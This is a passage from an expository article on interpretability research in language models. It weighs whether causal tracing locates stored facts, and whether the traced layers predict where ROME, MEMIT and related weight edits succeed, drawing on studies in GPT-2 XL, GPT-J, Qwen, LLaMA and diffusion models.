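The skipped layers are evidence against a strict version of the conjecture, at least for whole layers. In the Merkel example, suppose that layers 4 and 8 are enough to process the name. If any two layers would be enough, the states should have sufficed after the first two, layers 0 and 1, but they did not suffice until layer 9. The same reasoning applies to every primary path that skips a layer, which is a third of the paths in LLaMA and more than three-quarters in Qwen. Part of the difference may come from early attention, which has to gather the name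 before any MLP can recognize it. These results do not refute the conjecture directly, since it is only about middle MLPs.

The athlete experiments come closer, because they isolate MLPs in neighboring layers. Later MLPs depended on the outputs of earlier ones, so their order appears to matter. However, an MLP could depend on its neighbor without using any fact the neighbor retrieved. For example, layer 2 might always rescale the name in the same way, and layer 3 might need the name in that form. The third neuron test makes this less likely to be the full explanation, because earlier MLPs had already begun to combine the two names.

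Measurements on ordinary text give another reason to expect order to matter. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what different layers add to the hidden state, using about 100,000 tokens from WikiText. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer's output tended to oppose part of the output of the layer directly below it. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2 (0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite ones). Layers farther apart did not oppose each other this way. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction accordingly.

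A layer that corrects its neighbor may work less well elsewhere in the stack. The running total can also contain information that the next layer will remove, so the layers do not just accumulate facts. However, Patrawala and colleagues did not find this pattern of correction in GPT-2, the model family in which Meng and colleagues made their conjecture, so the pattern cannot explain why restoring single MLP outputs had so little effect in GPT-2 XL. Patrawala and colleagues also did not test whether the corrections affect factual recall specifically.

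The evidence suggests that layers are only partly interchangeable. Models can sometimes recall a fact through different layers, but those layers contribute different things and some depend on particular earlier ones. The claim about storage remains open. An MLP that plays no part in recalling Merkel's mother tongue might still be able to hold that fact if someone wrote it into its weights, and only an editing experiment can test this.

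## Does the traced location show where to edit a fact?

Causal tracing doesn't change a model's weights, so Meng and colleagues edited the weights to test whether the MLPs at the early site store facts. If a middle MLP stores the link between the Space Needle and Seattle, changing its weights should make the model place the building in another city. The model should also give the new answer when the prompt is reworded (generalization) and still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle (specificity). They argued that an edit with both properties would show that they understood in detail how the model stores facts.

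A single successful edit shows that the chosen MLP can hold the new fact, but not that it held the original one. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle MLP could hold any fact. If so, an edit should work even in a middle layer that had no part in storing the original fact. Editing can therefore support a claim about location only if edits work better at the traced location than elsewhere.

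### Writing a fact into one MLP

Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes only $W_{proj}$, the second matrix of one MLP. It treats this matrix as a memory: multiplying the matrix by a vector called the key returns a vector called the value. To make the key $k_*$ return a new value $v_*$, ROME replaces the matrix $W$ with

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

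The key represents the subject and is the vector of the MLP's neuron activations at the last subject token, averaged over 50 short random texts that end in the subject's name. The value represents the new fact. ROME finds it by adjusting the MLP's output at that token until the model predicts the new object, such as "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "The Space Needle is a". ROME also uses the matrix $C$, which summarizes the keys from Wikipedia text, to help keep the values of other keys intact.

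Multiplying the new matrix by $k_*$ gives $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$, so $v_*$ replaces the old output for this key, whatever that output contained. The search for $v_*$ runs through all the layers above the edit and can end at any vector that makes them produce "Paris". It doesn't involve finding "Seattle" in the weights, so it could succeed even if the MLP's old output had nothing to do with the city.

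ROME worked well as an editing method. Meng and colleagues tested it on 7,500 CounterFact records in GPT-2 XL. After the edit, the false object was more probable than the true one for practically every edited prompt and for 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about neighboring subjects, the true object was more probable 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also made the false object more probable for nearly every edited prompt, but the true object was more probable for only 40.4% of the neighbors.

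Besides the need to edit the reverse statement separately, informal tests soon found other limits that these scores don't measure. An edit that made English the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux had no effect when the prompt identified her by one of her films. An edit to what "cheese" comes from didn't change the answer for "fromage", but it sometimes changed the answers for "cheddar" and "feta". These results are what one would expect if the memory's keys are names, or vectors close to them. They show how narrow the edits are, but not whether the original facts were in the edited layer.

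### The sweep over layers and tokens

Meng and colleagues repeated the edits in GPT-2 XL at different layers and tokens, choosing the token by where they collected the key. Edits worked best at the last subject token, where generalization and specificity both peaked in the middle layers. At earlier or later tokens, one or both suffered. Generalization peaked at the 18th layer (layer 17 in the paper's traces, which count from 0), where the MLP trace also peaks. When they edited attention in late layers instead, the model repeated the new statement but did not apply it more widely.

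They concluded that they had identified where the model stores facts, and also how. The two experiments do agree, but there is another explanation. Suppose the original fact is stored elsewhere, and an edit needs only a distinctive key and a route to the end of the prompt. An edit at "Space" would harm specificity, because the model has not yet read the rest of the name and the key would also fit other names that begin this way. At "city", the key depends on the wording of the prompt, so the edit would generalize poorly. At "le", the lowest layers may not have assembled the name yet, and by the highest layers most of the transfer to the end of the prompt is over, which leaves the middle layers as the best place to edit.

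Like an edit, an activation restored in a causal trace has to identify the subject and reach the end of the prompt. The two experiments could therefore agree because both depend on how information about the subject moves through the network. Their agreement supports the claim that the early site is a good place to intervene much more than the claim that the fact is stored there.

### Comparing tracing and editing one fact at a time

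Hase and colleagues tested whether the traced location of an individual fact shows where to edit it. They traced 652 CounterFact facts in GPT-J by restoring MLP outputs in windows of five layers, then edited each fact with ROME at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, one layer at a time. Layers are numbered from 1, so layer 28 is the last.

In GPT-J, ROME and its mass-editing successor, MEMIT, normally edit within layers 4 to 9 (3 to 8 when counting from 0). Many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside this range, including some that peaked in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. The restoration window distorts peaks near the ends of the network, but that cannot explain the peaks at layers 16 to 20. If location mattered for editing, ROME should have worked poorly on these facts at its default layer, 6.

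To measure success, Hase and colleagues used a rewrite score, which is the rise in the false object's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(o_{\text{false}}) - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}$$

At layer 6, the correlation between the rewrite score and the fractional tracing effect was −0.13, so facts with a stronger trace at that layer tended to be slightly harder to edit there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. In a regression over all facts and layers, the edit layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

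The result held across many changes to the experiment. Tracing still failed to predict editing success when Hase and colleagues measured the effect only at the last subject token, used a window of ten layers, switched to a second dataset (zsRE, which consists of questions), or tested GPT-2 XL, the model in the original sweep. It also failed when they located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them. Because most facts might be so spread out that any edit touches part of them, they also examined the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers. For these, tracing added only 0.2 percentage points to the explained variance.

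### Four other editing tasks

Replacing a fact with a false one differs from causal tracing in several ways, and any of them might hide a connection. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four more tasks, in steps toward what tracing itself does. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the original task was to make the model answer "Sweden". The new tasks were:

- *Tracing Reversal*: make the model give the answer that it gives when the subject is noised.
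- *Fact Erasure*: make "Spain" less probable.
- *Fact Amplification*: make "Spain" more probable than it already is.
- *Fact Forcing*: add noise to the subject and make the model answer "Spain" anyway.

They ran each task with ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of one or five layers with a limit on how far each weight could change. Across all tasks and methods, the edit layer and tracing results together explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variance in rewrite scores than the edit layer alone.

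That maximum came from fine-tuning five layers in Fact Forcing. Fine-tuning one layer gave a gain of 2.7 points. Plots also showed a positive relationship at many individual layers, though with a lot of scatter. Fact Forcing is the task closest to tracing, since both start from a noised subject and try to restore the right answer. In the other tasks the subject is intact, so the edit has to change an answer the model can already produce.

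Hase and colleagues attribute the recovered connection to the noised input, because changing only the target or the direction of the edit did not produce it. But Fact Forcing gained only 0.3 points with ROME and 0.9 with MEMIT. Noise alone is therefore not enough, and the editing method must matter too. The task also has no practical use, because nobody needs a model to recognize a subject through random noise.

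### Averages and single facts

The original sweep compared two averages, while the later study compared individual facts. Both results can be correct. In this invented example, two facts have different traces but respond to edits in the same way:

| | Layer 5 | Layer 9 | Layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing effect, fact A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Tracing effect, fact B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average tracing effect | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
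| Edit score, both facts | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The average tracing effect and the edit score both peak at layer 9, although neither fact has its own tracing peak there. The layer alone predicts every edit score exactly, so adding the tracing effect doesn't improve the prediction. An average trace can therefore identify a good default layer for editing a model, even if the trace of the Space Needle prompt doesn't help in choosing where to edit the Space Needle fact.

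For this reason, the GPT-J results do not refute the original sweep, but they rule out the stronger interpretation that the sweep worked because each edit replaced a fact where the model stored it. If that were the reason, facts with a strong trace at a layer should have been easier to edit there than facts with a weak trace.

### How much was there to explain?

A second objection is that the edits worked too well for the comparison to be informative. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except layer 28. With scores this close to the maximum, even a perfect measure of storage would have had little variation to predict.

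According to the published figures, the regression on edit layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores and left a typical error of 0.073, so the total variance was about $0.073^2/(1-0.947) \approx 0.10$. Differences between averages of 96% and 99% are far too small to produce this much variance. Nearly all of it must come from layer 28, which means the average score there has to be below about 10%.

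Such a failure follows from the architecture. An edit at the last subject token in the last layer, like a state restored there, cannot affect the end of the prompt because no later layer can carry it there. The regression therefore mostly reflects the difference between one layer where this kind of edit can hardly work and other layers where it nearly always works. This makes it weak evidence that the choice of layer matters far more than tracing, at least for rewriting a fact with ROME.

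Other scores and tasks left more room, however. These are some of the results from GPT-J:

| Task and score | Method | Variance explained by layer | Added by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fact, rewrite score | ROME | 94.7% | 0.1 points |
| False fact, paraphrases | ROME | 27.9% | 2.4 points |
| False fact, neighboring subjects | ROME | 1.1% | 0.5 points |
| Tracing Reversal, rewrite score | ROME | 29.4% | 1.5 points |
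| Fact Erasure, rewrite score | ROME | 85.7% | 0.0 points |
| Fact Forcing, rewrite score | ROME | 42.2% | 0.3 points |
| Fact Forcing, rewrite score | Fine-tuning, five layers | 63.4% | 3.2 points |

For paraphrases, the edit layer left about 72% of the variance unexplained, and tracing accounted for only 2.4 percentage points of it, so a lack of variation cannot be why tracing explained so little. These gains also don't necessarily support the original account, because explained variance doesn't show whether a relationship is positive or negative. When Hase and colleagues averaged the scores for rewriting, paraphrases and neighbors, the relationship with tracing was somewhat negative at most layers.

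Imprecise tracing effects could still hide part of a real connection. A fact counted as known if the right object appeared anywhere in the model's next 36 tokens, so the object could have a low probability as the immediate next word. The Fact Erasure results include only the 489 of 652 facts where this probability was at least 2%. For the other quarter, the fractional tracing effect divides by a very small number and may be mostly noise. But tracing also added nothing in the erasure results, which exclude these facts.

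The best layer also depends on what counts as a good edit. Hase and colleagues had the unedited model write short descriptions of each subject, then measured how much each edit lowered the probability the model gave them. Edits in later layers generally lowered it less, which is mostly the opposite of the trend for the other scores.

### Why edits work away from the trace

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An override is plausible because a large enough addition to the running total at the last subject token can outweigh what other layers contribute, and $v_*$ is found by searching for such an addition.

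This explanation is close to the conjecture that any middle MLP could hold any fact, but it also covers layers outside the middle. In that sense the high rewrite scores support the conjecture, but they also undermine editing as a test of where a fact was stored before the edit. The support is limited because how well edits generalized did depend on the layer in GPT-2 XL.

Hase and colleagues find their hypothesis surprising because later layers depend on getting the right input from earlier ones, and arbitrarily reordering a transformer's layers does great damage. For this they cite the same study of layer order in BERT that Meng and colleagues used to support their conjecture. But an edit only adds one vector, which the researcher has fitted to the layers above it, and this disrupts the network much less than reordering its layers.

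*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* offers a different explanation, based on the minimal paths of layers that Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg found in LLaMA 3.1 and Qwen3. If a name has to pass through several transformations before the model can recall a fact, an edit may succeed because it intervenes at one of them, whether or not the fact is in that layer. The evidence comes from inserting activations, not from comparing edits on and off the paths.

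The proposal fits the sweep in GPT-2 XL, where edits generalized best in layers that tracing also identifies. It fits the rewrite scores in GPT-J less well, because edits there worked at layer 25 of 28. In LLaMA and Qwen, the subject's states usually need no further processing after the first quarter of the network, so unless GPT-J is very different, layer 25 is not a necessary stage for most facts. Necessity might explain where edits generalize, but a simple rewrite doesn't seem to require editing a necessary layer. To test this, one could edit each fact at a layer on its path and at a neighboring layer that the path skips, then compare the paraphrase scores.

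### Edits at random locations

A related experiment on truthfulness shows how an editing method can make a location look special. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied Alpaca-7B, a LLaMA model trained to follow instructions, using 817 questions that people often answer wrongly. Following an earlier study, they trained a classifier on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to tell true answers from false ones, then selected the 16 heads whose classifiers were most accurate.

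They first made a simple edit to these heads, adding the average difference between the activations for true and false answers. The model's answers became more truthful while staying informative. The same edit at 16 random heads did much less, and often had no noticeable effect. By the usual standard, this would be good evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

Next, Wang and Veitch looked for the best possible edit at a given set of heads. They trained a rank-one change to the weights that combine the heads' outputs, restricted to those heads, so that the model would prefer true answers to false ones. At the selected heads, this worked about as well as training the corresponding weights of all heads, but it often worked just as well at the random heads. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and editing five of them individually worked as well as training all heads.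 The classifier had not been especially accurate on any of the five.

So the selected heads' advantage came largely from the weaker editing method. The edit came from the same activations used to choose these heads, which may have favored them. The selected heads still kept a small advantage when the model only had to rank fixed answers.

The study did not use causal tracing or examine MLPs or the recall of single facts, and more locations may work for making a model generally more truthful than for changing one fact, such as where a building is. The study's lesson about controls still applies to ROME. The original ROME sweep made the right kind of comparison by including edits at other tokens and layers, but it used the same method everywhere, with a key suited to tokens where the model has already read the subject's full name. The sweep shows where ROME works best, and a method designed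 for another location might narrow the gap between that location and ROME's best one.

### The same site in diffusion models

Park and Jo adapted MEMIT to the masked diffusion models LLaDA and Dream, where their traces had also found the early site, and edited CounterFact facts in batches of 500. Edits worked best at the last subject token, still worked well at the first, and were much worse after the subject. They worked at many layers, but best in the early-to-middle range. This range overlapped with the traced site but didn't match it, so Park and Jo chose each model's edit layers by testing edits directly.

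The strong results at the first subject token in LLaDA and Dream fit the explanation that an edit needs a distinctive key, because that token's representation can draw on the full name. In GPT-2 XL, the representation of "Space" cannot contain information about "Needle", and edits at earlier tokens did poorly. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models and editing methods also differ.

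Even at a well-chosen location, an edit can fail for unrelated reasons. Park and Jo tested new objects of one to four tokens, with 200 facts for each length, and counted how often the edited model produced the new object:

| Model | Type | One token | Four tokens | Four tokens, corrected edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | Left to right | 98% | 89% | – |
| LLaDA-8B | Diffusion | 92% | 27% | 73% |
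| Qwen2.5-7B | Left to right | 100% | 95% | – |
| Dream-7B | Diffusion | 97% | 34% | 80% |

The diffusion models fill in a long answer over several steps, but the original edit prepared them only for an answer in which every token was still masked. In LLaDA, filling in one correct token spoiled the rest of the answer in 33% to 53% of the cases that had looked successful at the start. The corrected edit also prepared the models for partly filled answers. It changed the same layers, so the original edit's low scores did not mean that the location was wrong.

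### Attention edits in Qwen

Qwen models can be used to test whether tracing at least identifies the right kind of module to edit. Choe and colleagues argue that these models store many facts in early attention, and present this as relevant to targeted editing. If they are right, edits to early attention should work better in Qwen than in LLaMA, and MLP edits in Qwen should leave part of the old fact in place.

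Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment in *Balancing Knowledge Updates*. They traced 1,000 prompts in Qwen2.5-7B and found strong MLP effects in the middle layers at the last subject token, along with attention effects in roughly the first five layers. Their method, IntAttn-Edit, applies the key-value idea to both MLP and attention modules. For attention, the key is the combined output of the heads, and the edit changes the matrix that turns this output into the module's contribution to the hidden state. The size of each module's update depends on its share of the measured causal effect.

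Liu and colleagues report that this method beats existing ones that edit only MLPs, and that dividing the update according to the traces keeps performance within the best range. These results give some support for using an average trace to plan edits, but weaker support for the claim that Qwen's attention stores facts. A method that changes two sets of weights has more freedom to fit new facts, so it could do better even if only the MLPs had held the old ones. Changing early attention may also alter how the model represents the subject, which would affect every later step of recall.

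Comparing attention edits, MLP edits and combined edits, each with the same number of adjustable weights, would distinguish between these possibilities. The comparison would need to include a LLaMA model in which early attention has little effect in the traces. If attention edits helped as much in that model as in Qwen, the benefit would not depend on the location that tracing found.
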